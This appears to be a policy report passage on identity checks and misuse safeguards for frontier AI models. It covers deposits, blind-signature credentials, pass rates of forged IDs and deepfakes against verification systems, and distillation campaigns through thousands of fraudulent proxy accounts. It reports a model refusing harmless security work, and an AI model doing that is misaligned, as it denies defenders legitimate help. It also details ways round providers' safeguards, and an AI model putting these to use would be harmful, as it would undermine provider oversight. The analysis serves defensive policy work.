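Some misuse is visible only over many requests. Hundreds of related questions about a company's network may show that someone is preparing an attack, even if each question could be harmless on its own. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. To detect it, a provider has to keep records and recognise which accounts belong together. Shared payment details, devices or habits may be enough to link the accounts without a name.

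The provider does need records of conversations, which zero-retention contracts do not allow it to keep. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering such contracts for its most capable models and kept conversations for 30 days. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms then could not adopt the models because storing their confidential data would have broken privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

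Anthropic's answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud. Nobody at Anthropic reads them, and the customer's staff handle the alerts. This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but it is much less suitable if the customer is a shell company set up to misuse the model, because the people who caused the alerts would also handle them. The provider would first have to establish that the company was honest, which brings back the identity check. Each customer also sees only its own logs, so it cannot spot a pattern that continues in another company's account.

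Resellers create a different gap because they can combine many people's requests in one account or divide one person's requests among several. The provider may notice unusual traffic, but it cannot easily tell which requests came from the same person.

### Deposits

A provider can also make abuse expensive without asking for a name. Under a deposit scheme, a new user pays a sum that the provider returns after, say, a year, unless the user breaks the rules. If the deposit is D and the chance of catching an abuser is q, the abuser loses qD on average. The deposit deters abuse if qD is greater than V, the abuser's gain.

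Deposits work best against people who need many accounts. The rival developer in the earlier example needed 334 accounts to collect ten million answers for distillation. With a $100 deposit on each, it would have to risk $33,400, and pay again to replace every account the company closed. An honest user would lose only the interest, about $5 a year at 5%. But to deter someone who values a single account at $10,000 and has a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000, which few honest individuals could pay.

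Someone also has to decide what counts as abuse. If the provider keeps forfeited deposits, it profits from ruling against its users, so an independent body should hold the money or hear appeals. A classifier's flag alone would be a poor reason to take a deposit, since most flags may be false. A deposit is also anonymous only if the payment method is, and a bank card is not, because the bank knows the cardholder's name.

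### Anonymous limits on use

A provider can also limit use without learning who is using the model. Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, lets people show a website that they have passed an earlier test without revealing which visitor they were. An AI company could use the same method to sell tokens, each good for one request, that it could not connect with their buyers.

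The method relies on a blind signature. The user's device picks a random number as its token, multiplies it by a secret number to disguise it, and sends the result to the issuer. The issuer takes payment and signs the disguised number. The device then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. The table shows the arithmetic with small numbers, where each product is replaced by its remainder after division by 33.

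| Step | Who does it | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the token 5, using the secret number 2 | Device | 5 × 2³ = 40, remainder 7 |
| Sign it with the secret exponent 7 | Issuer | 7⁷ = 823,543, remainder 28 |
| Remove the disguise | Device | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 |
| Check the signature with the public exponent 3 | AI service | 14³ = 2,744, remainder 5 |

The last result matches the token, so the signature is genuine. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the service sees 5 and 14. Even if the two compare records, they cannot match the purchase to the request, because a different disguise could have turned another token into 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and first scramble the token with a one-way function. The service records each spent token so that it can refuse any token presented a second time.

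Fetching a separate token for every request is cumbersome. A newer design, anonymous rate-limited credentials, replaces the tokens with one credential that allows a set number of requests a day, such as 1,000. The issuer signs a disguised secret key once. For each request, the device sends a tag computed from the key, the date and a counter, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is valid and the counter is between 1 and 1,000. Reusing a counter on the same day produces the same tag, so the service detects it. After 1,000 requests, the device has no unused counters until the next day.

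A stricter version takes the deposit of anyone who reuses a counter to get around the daily limit. With each request, the device also reveals one point on a line, y = k + ax, where k is the user's secret key, a depends on the date and counter, and x depends on the request. Anyone with two points on the same line can work out k, but one point is not enough. If k is 7 and a is 3, the first request might give the point (2, 13), and a second request with the same counter that day might give (5, 22). The slope is (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, so k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Whoever works out k can claim the deposit linked to it. This enforces the daily limit automatically but does not detect harmful requests made within it.

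The limits on these credentials apply to each credential, not each person, and a person can buy several unless the issuer also charges a deposit or asks for a personhood credential. The credentials also conflict with monitoring, because the provider cannot recognise a pattern of misuse if nothing connects one request with the next. As a compromise, all requests from one credential could share a pseudonym for a month. This would reduce privacy somewhat but let the provider look for patterns within that month. The provider would still lose track of the user when the pseudonym changed.

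### Institutions that vouch for their members

A university could confirm to an AI company that someone is on its research staff, identifying the person only by a pseudonym. If the person misused the model, the company would report the pseudonym to the university, which could identify and discipline the employee. Institutions would have a reason to vouch carefully, because those that didn't could lose access for all their members.

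Having an institution vouch for its members moves the identity check to an organisation that may be better placed to carry it out. A laboratory head who has worked beside a colleague for three years knows more about that colleague than a company with a photographed passport and a selfie. But an employer that recruits remotely may have relied on the same kind of photograph. The North Korean IT workers who used OnlyFake's documents were looking for remote work, and an employer that hired one could vouch for a false identity. Vouching also doesn't help people who belong to no recognised institution, including many volunteers who maintain open-source software.

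### Liability and insurance

Courts and legislatures could make developers pay for harm that their models help cause. Under a negligence rule, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the developer might cite its identity checks as evidence that it did take care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took reasonable care, so it has a reason to reduce harm by whatever method works best, whether that is a classifier, a deposit or a passport check. Insurers could add pressure by testing a developer's safeguards and charging more if they are weak.

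Liability works less well for the worst cases. A company with $1 billion in assets cannot pay for $10 billion of damage, so it has a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the possible loss. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the shortfall, but insurers have little experience from which to price rare disasters. Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference, which is hard if the attacker could have used another. And a court would struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country.

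### Whether blanket safeguards block defenders

The main objection to applying the same safeguards to every user is that defenders lose more than attackers. Within a day of Fable 5's release, security researchers complained that it refused harmless work. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, cites Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who wrote that the model would not read a blog post related to security. Matt Suiche of the start-up Tolmo found that just asking for secure code triggered a fallback. That mistake is particularly bad because it discourages programmers from preventing flaws.

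Suiche nevertheless thought it sensible to start with strict limits and relax them over time, since limits that were too loose could help an attacker. The later improvement in Anthropic's biology classifier gives this argument some support. The restricted model also remained useful to defenders. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that the security leaders who asked the US government to lift its June order argued that losing Fable 5 left defenders weaker. They would have had little reason to ask for its return if the classifiers had made it useless to them.

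Safeguards that apply to every user reduce the number of people who need to be verified. If the ordinary model can answer a student's question about vaccines or help a programmer fix a flaw, neither has to submit a passport, and the developer can examine the remaining applicants more carefully. Verified tiers are still needed because even better classifiers cannot tell a defender from an attacker when both send the same request.

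### How long a restriction can last

Every restriction on a closed model, whether it depends on identity or on the content of requests, loses much of its value once people can download an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average delay of four months since January 2026.

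Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months in October, based on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model | Available by October 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organisations | 165 |
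| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Available by October 2026 | 171 |

Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The comparison also predates the November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which may have narrowed the gap.

If the delay stays at six or seven months, people will be able to download a model that matches October's leading models by about spring 2027. For an attacker who can wait, the only benefit of a false identity is getting the capability a few months early. The delay still matters if defenders use it to repair their software, but even a perfect identity check on closed models would not extend it.

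Someone who downloads such a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. To leave room for working memory, a customer might rent two dozen for about $50 an hour at the price used earlier, and an order that small would get only a remote check.

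## How often forged documents, faces and voices pass

Pessimists and supporters of stronger identity checks disagree first about the attack pass rate, the share of attacks that a check wrongly accepts. A remote check with a pass rate of 0.1% is a serious obstacle even to someone who can buy forgeries for $15, but at 30% it is hardly an obstacle. Researchers, government laboratories and verification companies have published figures, but they tested different forgeries on different systems, and few tested a check from start to finish.

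The share of forgeries that pass a check means little without the share of genuine applicants it rejects. Detection software usually gives each image a score, and the operator sets the score needed to pass. Raising that threshold stops more forgeries but also rejects more genuine applicants.

### Forged documents in the laboratory

For the test of nine public models described earlier, Das and colleagues used generative AI to put new text and portraits into reconstructed European and Indian card designs. They printed the 140 cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices, for a total of 560 images. At the default settings, between 24% and 37% of these images got past the models. The table gives the results for five of the models.

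| Model | Forgeries passed (default setting) | Genuine rejected (default setting) | Genuine rejected if 10% of forgeries pass | Genuine rejected if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 42.2% | 73.0% |
| DINOv2 | 27.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Two-Branch | 32.1% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 26.5% | 78.2% |

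GPT-5 accepted the most forgeries of the five models at its default setting, but it performed best when the researchers set each model to reject 90% of them. Two-Branch, a specialised model trained on older sets of document images, did worse than random guessing, accepting 32% of the forgeries and only 18% of the genuine documents.

The sample is closer to 140 than to 560, because the four photographs of each card are not independent tests. With 140 cards, a measured pass rate of 25% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Das and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and warn against treating it as a certification of products in use. They report that in earlier competitions, models trained on companies' large private collections of documents did much better than models trained on public collections. Commercial products therefore probably let through fewer of these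 cards, though nobody has published a test of them on the same set.

By contrast, Vinogradov (2026) concluded in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that off-the-shelf image generators are a limited threat to any check that examines material and texture. Vinogradov asked publicly available generators to create documents from scratch, place a template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait and add text, then inspected the results as a document examiner would. Documents made from scratch often had unreadable lettering, and several models put a bear on a Californian licence. Editing a template worked better, but the models smoothed away fine security patterns, and the new portraits lacked the irregular ink dots or engraved texture of a real card.

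Both results can be right because the two studies tested different things. Vinogradov asked whether a specialist looking closely could find signs of forgery, but did not count how many forgeries would pass or try them on a verification system. Das and colleagues asked whether public software could detect a forgery from an ordinary photograph. A forged card can show signs that a specialist would find and still get past the software. Das and colleagues also printed their forgeries, so the camera recorded real plastic and ink, whereas Vinogradov examined a purely digital image. Printing leaves its own traces, but they help only if the software recognises them.

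Vinogradov accepts much of this. Blur, compression or poor light can hide the details an examiner relies on, and some verification companies seem to judge little more than a document's general appearance. A provider can demand sharper images. Vinogradov also cites advice from Singapore's financial regulator to ask for a short video of the customer tilting the document, because a hologram, unlike a flat copy, changes with the angle.

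The risk also depends on the document's language. In 200 attempts by Das and colleagues to insert text, the AI reproduced the script correctly in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. A check that examines lettering closely can therefore find many more errors on a forged Bengali card than on a forged American licence.

### Commercial document checks

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in a trial called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Between July 2025 and January 2026, its testers used more than 2,000 identity documents from 24 US states, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar announcement from Microblink, one of the participating companies. A federal forensic laboratory helped supply the fake documents.

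Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems tested accepted more fakes than the Department of Homeland Security's threshold allowed, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One system rejected only 0.6% of the genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Both systems accepted more fakes than the 10% limit in NIST's guidelines.

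The best system did far better. The department did not name the companies, but Microblink has published its own results, which match the department's description of the best system. Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine documents. At $15 a forgery, an attacker would spend about $1,700 on average to get past it, compared with about $109 for the system that accepted 13.8% of the fakes.

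One system in the trial did well, which supports the view that stronger checks are technically possible, but five failed, which supports pessimists about what a typical buyer may get. The results are anonymous, so a company choosing a product learns only which vendors were pleased enough with their results to identify themselves. Biometric Update also doesn't give a separate pass rate for fakes made with AI, so the trial can't show whether they are harder to detect than other good fakes.

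An earlier round of the trial had 12 participants and used 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. The department never released the detailed results, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, but it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. NIST's limit comes from that recommendation. The later results suggest some vendors still have trouble meeting it.

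### Face matching and liveness detection

Most products are better at comparing faces than at examining documents. In the face-matching part of the Homeland Security trial, 10 of the 16 systems met all the department's thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Most of the difficulty came from impostors of the same demographic group as the person on the document. On the median system, these impostors passed 11 times as often as impostors in general, and only seven of the 16 systems kept their pass rate acceptably low. Shufti, one of the five best, says that 50 of 250,000 such comparisons (0.02%) produced a false match.

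These figures apply only to impostors who use their own faces. A good face matcher will accept a good face swap, so liveness detection or a check on the camera has to stop the swap.

Liveness detection did worse than face matching. The department tested six active systems, which ask the user to move, and 12 passive ones, which do not. Three active systems but only one passive system met its threshold for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

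| System | Attacks passed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | about 6% |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |

*Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, from Biometric Update, reports that Identy.io itself disclosed which of the anonymous results was its own. Its system stopped every attack but rejected slightly more than 5% of genuine users, the department's limit. A company that wants very few customer complaints might reasonably choose Paravision's system and accept that about one attack in 60 will pass.

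The earlier round had a similar spread of results. Testers carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks, and four of the 21 liveness systems stopped all of them. The median system let through 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, and the worst let through 88%.

In NIST's 2023 evaluation, the pass rate depended heavily on the kind of attack. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive detection algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. The table gives the lowest pass rate achieved by any algorithm in the impersonation tests while rejecting no more than 1% of the genuine images. NIST did not disclose the attacks that few developers could detect.

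| Kind of attack | Images | Lowest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these results, so a buyer would have had to choose which attacks it most wanted to stop. Combining the scores of four good algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack. Developers and attackers have both had three years to improve since then. Ngan and colleagues left out active systems, special cameras and injection attacks.

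Injection attacks are the largest gap in this public testing. The best-known results are laboratory findings that the vendors then announce, such as those from the 40-day test in which iProov's product blocked every attempt. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* describes a test of about four months in which Oz Forensics' software blocked every attempt to inject photographs, recorded and live video, deepfakes and morphed faces, and rejected no genuine users.

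These tests may well be sound, but vendors have no reason to publicise failures, so the public might hear only about the products that passed. The Homeland Security trials are more informative because the department also published the failures. Few of the products it tested stopped every forgery.

### Deepfake detectors and human reviewers

A provider that cannot trust the camera feed may try to detect a deepfake from the video itself. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, on 271 real and 2,420 AI-generated clips of people speaking in public. It measured how often each detector rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing would score 50%.

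| Detector | Earlier test set | DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% |

The detector with the best score on the earlier set did no better than chance on the new one. Videos from commercial generators were harder to detect than those from open ones. On the commercial clips, DFD-FCG scored 34.5%, which means it usually gave the fakes lower suspicion scores than the real videos.

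Detectors of fake still images have the same weakness. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) reports that public detectors, used as released, averaged only 18% to 30% accuracy on images from three recent commercial generators. NIST's *GenAI* project estimates that performance usually drops by 45% to 50% between academic tests and practical use, and is building a harder set of test images. A vendor's laboratory score is therefore weak evidence of how well its detector will catch fakes from a generator released after the test.

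Shykula and colleagues also asked people to judge the clips. They recognised 52.6% of the AI-generated videos and 76.0% of the real ones. At that accuracy, people checking identities would have accepted 47.4% of the fakes and rejected 24.0% of the genuine applicants. People had recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older sets of deepfakes, so the newer videos were harder to recognise.

Studies differ widely on how well people identify AI-generated portraits. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) were right 54% of the time. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people, who each judged 20 portraits between August 2025 and January 2026. That average is less impressive than it looks, though still well above guessing, because two-thirds of the portraits in their collection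 were AI-generated and answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

The images may explain much of the difference. Kim and Kim used portraits from two generators available in July 2025, and people found those from ChatGPT-4o harder to identify than those from Google's Imagen 3. Accuracy also varied with the viewer's age. Among people using phones, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or roughly 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. A verification company can choose and train its reviewers, but an untrained employee at a small web host may do no better than the public.

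These viewers saw only a single picture or a silent five-second clip, whereas a reviewer can compare the face with the document and check the device and the applicant's other details. The reviewer in the Amsterdam case reportedly noticed a man's face with a woman's document, which takes no skill in spotting deepfakes. The clips in DF26 were also wholly synthetic scenes of public speaking, not faces swapped to match a passport. Still, the studies show that a reviewer who relies only on whether a face looks real will miss many good fakes.

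### Voices

Researchers have measured much less about how often forged voices pass. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a review of how well people and software detect synthetic evidence, describes a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than chance at recognizing AI-generated images, audio and text. This appears to be a 2024 study by Frank and colleagues, which Kim and Kim also cite for a similar finding.

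That is a reason to doubt that support agents can recognize a cloned voice, but it doesn't measure how often clones get through account recovery. An agent on the telephone hears compressed audio and may never have heard the real customer, so even a poor clone might pass. But agents usually ask questions too, and a caller with a good clone might still fail by not knowing the answers or by taking suspiciously long to give them in the right voice. The Homeland Security trials and NIST's 2023 evaluation covered only documents and faces.

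### What verification companies detect

Laboratory tests use forgeries that the testers chose, whereas verification companies see real attacks but can count only the ones they recognise. Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* covers about 27 million selfies from early 2026 that the company's software rejected for fraud-related reasons.

| | No AI content detected | AI content detected |
|---|---|---|
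| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

Of the rejected selfies, 76.5% contained no detected AI content, and 86.2% were presentation attacks. Even attackers who injected a video used one of a real person about three times as often as an AI-generated one. Deepfake detectors don't help against videos of real people because the footage is genuine. Persona says some of these people were tricked into recording themselves, while others accepted payment to do so without fully understanding why. In early 2025, it reported that criminals were selling packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12.

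Persona's figure of 27 million counts rejected attempts. Persona describes groups that use bots or AI to launch hundreds of thousands of crude attacks, which one of its employees calls "fraud slop". A few such groups could account for much of the total. A skilled attacker who succeeded at the first attempt would not be counted. Persona also counted all these rejections as fraud, although its customers set their own thresholds and a selfie that fails at one company might pass at another.

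Entrust's *2027 Identity Fraud Report* covers the year to August 2026. The share of documents that Entrust identified as fraudulent fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, the lowest in the report's eight-year history. But the forgeries it detected were more sophisticated. Entrust classified 39% as medium sophistication, up from about 2% a year earlier, while easy ones fell from 97.8% to 59.8%. Together, these figures imply that detected easy forgeries fell by half, from about 3.0% of all documents to 1.5%, while medium ones rose from about 0.06% to almost 1%.

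A change this sudden may partly reflect a difference in how Entrust classifies or detects forgeries. Entrust also counts skilled alterations and realistic counterfeits as "medium", so a forgery with that label was not necessarily made with AI. Physical counterfeits made up 61.1% of the document fraud it detected, up from 46.7% a year earlier, while digitally altered documents fell from 34.8% to 28.4%. If generative AI were simply replacing older methods, these shares would more likely have moved the other way, although a forger can use AI to design a card and then print it.

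Entrust's detections of deepfakes rose by 165%, but part of that increase may come from running more checks. Entrust reports that the number of injection attacks grew by 224% while their rate rose by only 40%. If both figures describe the same set of checks, Entrust ran about 2.3 times as many checks as the year before, and deepfakes detected per check rose by only about 15%. Financial services accounted for 93.5% of the deepfakes it detected, so these figures are weak evidence about customers of AI companies.

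By contrast, AU10TIX's *AI-Generated Identity Fraud Dominates Financial Services as Confirmed Fraud Rates Rise* (2026) reports confirmed fraud in 3.89% of verification requests in the company's data from financial companies for the first quarter of 2026. The rate rose for every type of document. AU10TIX found a "Synthetic Pattern" in 47.5% of the confirmed cases and "Text Deepfakes" in 34.3%, and concluded that AI-generated fraud had become the dominant threat.

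AU10TIX's announcement does not define either category. A case might belong to both, so adding the two percentages could count some cases twice. A service like OnlyFake, which filled in templates mostly with ordinary software, could produce thousands of documents with a common pattern, and it is unclear whether AU10TIX would count them as AI-generated. Its figures therefore cannot establish that AI dominates.

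The three companies' headline figures may also conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different things. Persona counted selfies, Entrust's 2.5% refers to documents, and AU10TIX counted whole verification requests from payment, banking and trading companies. If someone submitted an AI-altered document with a stolen selfie of a real person, AU10TIX could count the attempt as AI fraud, while Persona could count the selfie as one made without AI.

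AU10TIX, Persona and Entrust all sell identity verification, so each profits if customers think their current checks are inadequate. AU10TIX has the most obvious interest in presenting AI as the main danger. Persona's finding that most attacks are crude is less alarming, which makes it slightly more credible, but it also helps Persona sell its tools for examining devices and behaviour. Entrust uses its figures to argue for combining several kinds of check, which it sells.

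### Why detected forgeries cannot settle the question

Even if honestly reported, data of this kind would leave out the attacks that passed, which matter most. Suppose attackers send 1,000 crude forgeries and 1,000 made with AI, and the check catches 95% of the crude ones and 50% of the AI ones. The data would then leave out 50 crude forgeries and 500 made with AI.

| | Attempts | Caught | Passed |
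|---|---|---|---|
| Crude forgeries | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| AI forgeries | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| AI share | 50% | 34% | 91% |

The company would report that AI was involved in only about a third of the fraud it detected, while AI accounted for nine-tenths of the fraud that succeeded. If its software were worse at recognising AI forgeries, the problem would seem even smaller.

Persona's figures have the same uncertainty. Its software rejected 20.7 million attacks that didn't use AI. If it catches 95% of such attacks, about 1.1 million others passed. The share of successful attacks that used AI then depends on how well the software catches AI content, which Persona's report does not include.

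| AI attacks caught | AI attacks that passed | AI share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 64,000 | 6% |
| 95% | 334,000 | 23% |
| 50% | 6.4 million | 85% |

Persona's 27 million rejections are consistent with all three rows, so they cannot show that AI is a minor cause of successful fraud. They do show that attackers still make many crude attempts, so a provider should guard against ordinary photographs and masks.

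Trends are just as hard to interpret. Entrust's document fraud rate fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, which the company takes as evidence of progress. It may be right, but the rate would have fallen by the same amount if attackers had sent as many forgeries as before and Entrust's software had caught 77% of them instead of 95%. Better forgeries could cause such a drop in detection. The rise in detected deepfakes is also ambiguous, because a company that improves its detector will find more deepfakes even if attackers send no more of them.

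To measure how many forgeries pass its identity check, a company needs another way to find out who applicants really are. A bank eventually discovers many of its mistakes when loans go unpaid or victims complain, and can trace them back to the original checks. An AI company gets much less of this information. It could recheck a random sample of accepted customers by a stronger method, such as reading a passport chip or meeting in person. It could also hire testers to submit forgeries, without telling the people who run the check, and count how many pass.

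### The missing pass rates

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how often forgeries pass the checks that guard their models. Persona runs some of those checks, but its report does not separate AI companies from customers in other industries. No compute provider has published a figure for its small accounts either. The two AI companies may know their rates from private testing and may prefer to keep them from attackers. But a regulator could ask to see the rates in confidence, and an outside laboratory could confirm them without revealing which attacks it used.

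Multiplying the error rates from the public trials cannot fill this gap. The Homeland Security testers measured document checks, face matching and liveness detection separately, while an applicant for Daybreak Blue may have to pass several of them in one session. Suppose a document check accepts 0.88% of fakes and a liveness check accepts 1.7% of attacks. If their failures were independent, the two together would let through about 0.015% of attacks, or one in about 6,700. If everything that fooled the document check also fooled the liveness check, the rate would be 0.88%, or one in 114. With a document check that accepts 13.8% of fakes, the same liveness check would let through between about 0.23% and 1.7%. These ranges cover only presentation attacks. An attacker who injects a good face swap may have quite different odds of passing, and independent public figures are scarcest for that kind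 of attack.

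## Whether the verified person is the one who uses the account

An identity check that stopped every forgery would still not show who uses the account afterwards. At AI companies, there is more public evidence of this problem than of forged documents, mostly because Anthropic has described how Chinese developers reached its Claude models through thousands of accounts that hid their identities.

### Forged, lent, stolen and resold accounts

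Besides accounts opened with forged identities or by straw account holders, a provider has to deal with honest customers' accounts that other people use. Colleagues may share an account, or a thief may take it over, sometimes by stealing its API key, a code that software sends to show which account to charge. A reseller may use all these kinds of accounts at once.

| Situation | Is the name on the account true? | Proposals that address it |
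|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | No | Passport chips, secured cameras, meetings |
| Straw account holder | Yes, but the holder is not the user | Limits per person, deposits, repeated face checks |
| Shared login | Yes, for one of the users | Single sign-on, repeated face checks |
| Stolen account or key | Yes, but the owner is not the user | Security keys, approved network addresses |
| Reseller | Sometimes | Monitoring across accounts, bans on resale |

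If face checks are repeated, a recruiter has to stay in touch with every straw account holder. Safeguards that screen every request apply equally to all five situations.

### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude to people in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

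The White House made a similar accusation in a memo of 23 April. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo's author, Michael Kratsios, on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The memo named no company, according to Defense One (2026).

Anthropic next accused Alibaba in a 10 June letter to two senators. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The average account made about 26 exchanges a day, so the limit of 1,000 requests a day in the earlier distillation example would not have slowed it.

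By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five of them. The Alibaba total covers some of the same weeks as the one in the June letter, so adding them could count some activity twice.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest days |
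| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Moonshot's case shows that the person using an account may be a customer of the account holder. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. That customer didn't know they were using Claude, so even if they had identified themselves truthfully, they would have done so to Moonshot rather than Anthropic.

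The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported on the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to a headline in PC Gamer. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later named among the seven developers. Tian called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said that distillation is a common technique. It is, and Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the charge about false accounts.

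Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind them. A joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA on 8 September gave the accusations some support. It named six Chinese companies and described campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. However, the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own data.

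These disclosures are strong evidence that large numbers of accounts hide their real users, but they don't show that identity checks failed 24,000 times. Anthropic began asking some users for a document and selfie only in April 2026, after the February disclosure, and most accounts still never go through the check. Anthropic says the proxy services used false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, but it doesn't say how many accounts had passed a check or how many belonged to straw account holders. The disclosures are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if every user had to show a passport.

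### The resale market

Distillation is only part of the demand for these accounts. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes an open market of proxy services whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Qian does not estimate how many people use these services. Customers usually pay one yuan for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and discounts run from 70% to 90%.

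People whom Anthropic tries to exclude pay less than its legitimate customers. According to Qian, this is because resellers divide flat-rate subscriptions among many customers, sometimes buy accounts opened with stolen cards, and may sell records of their customers' conversations as training data. Nobody has established how common sales of these records are. Resellers can also substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer chose. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services by the German research centre CISPA, in which a model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model.

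The market recovers quickly from bans because different people supply accounts, run the proxies and sell to customers. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

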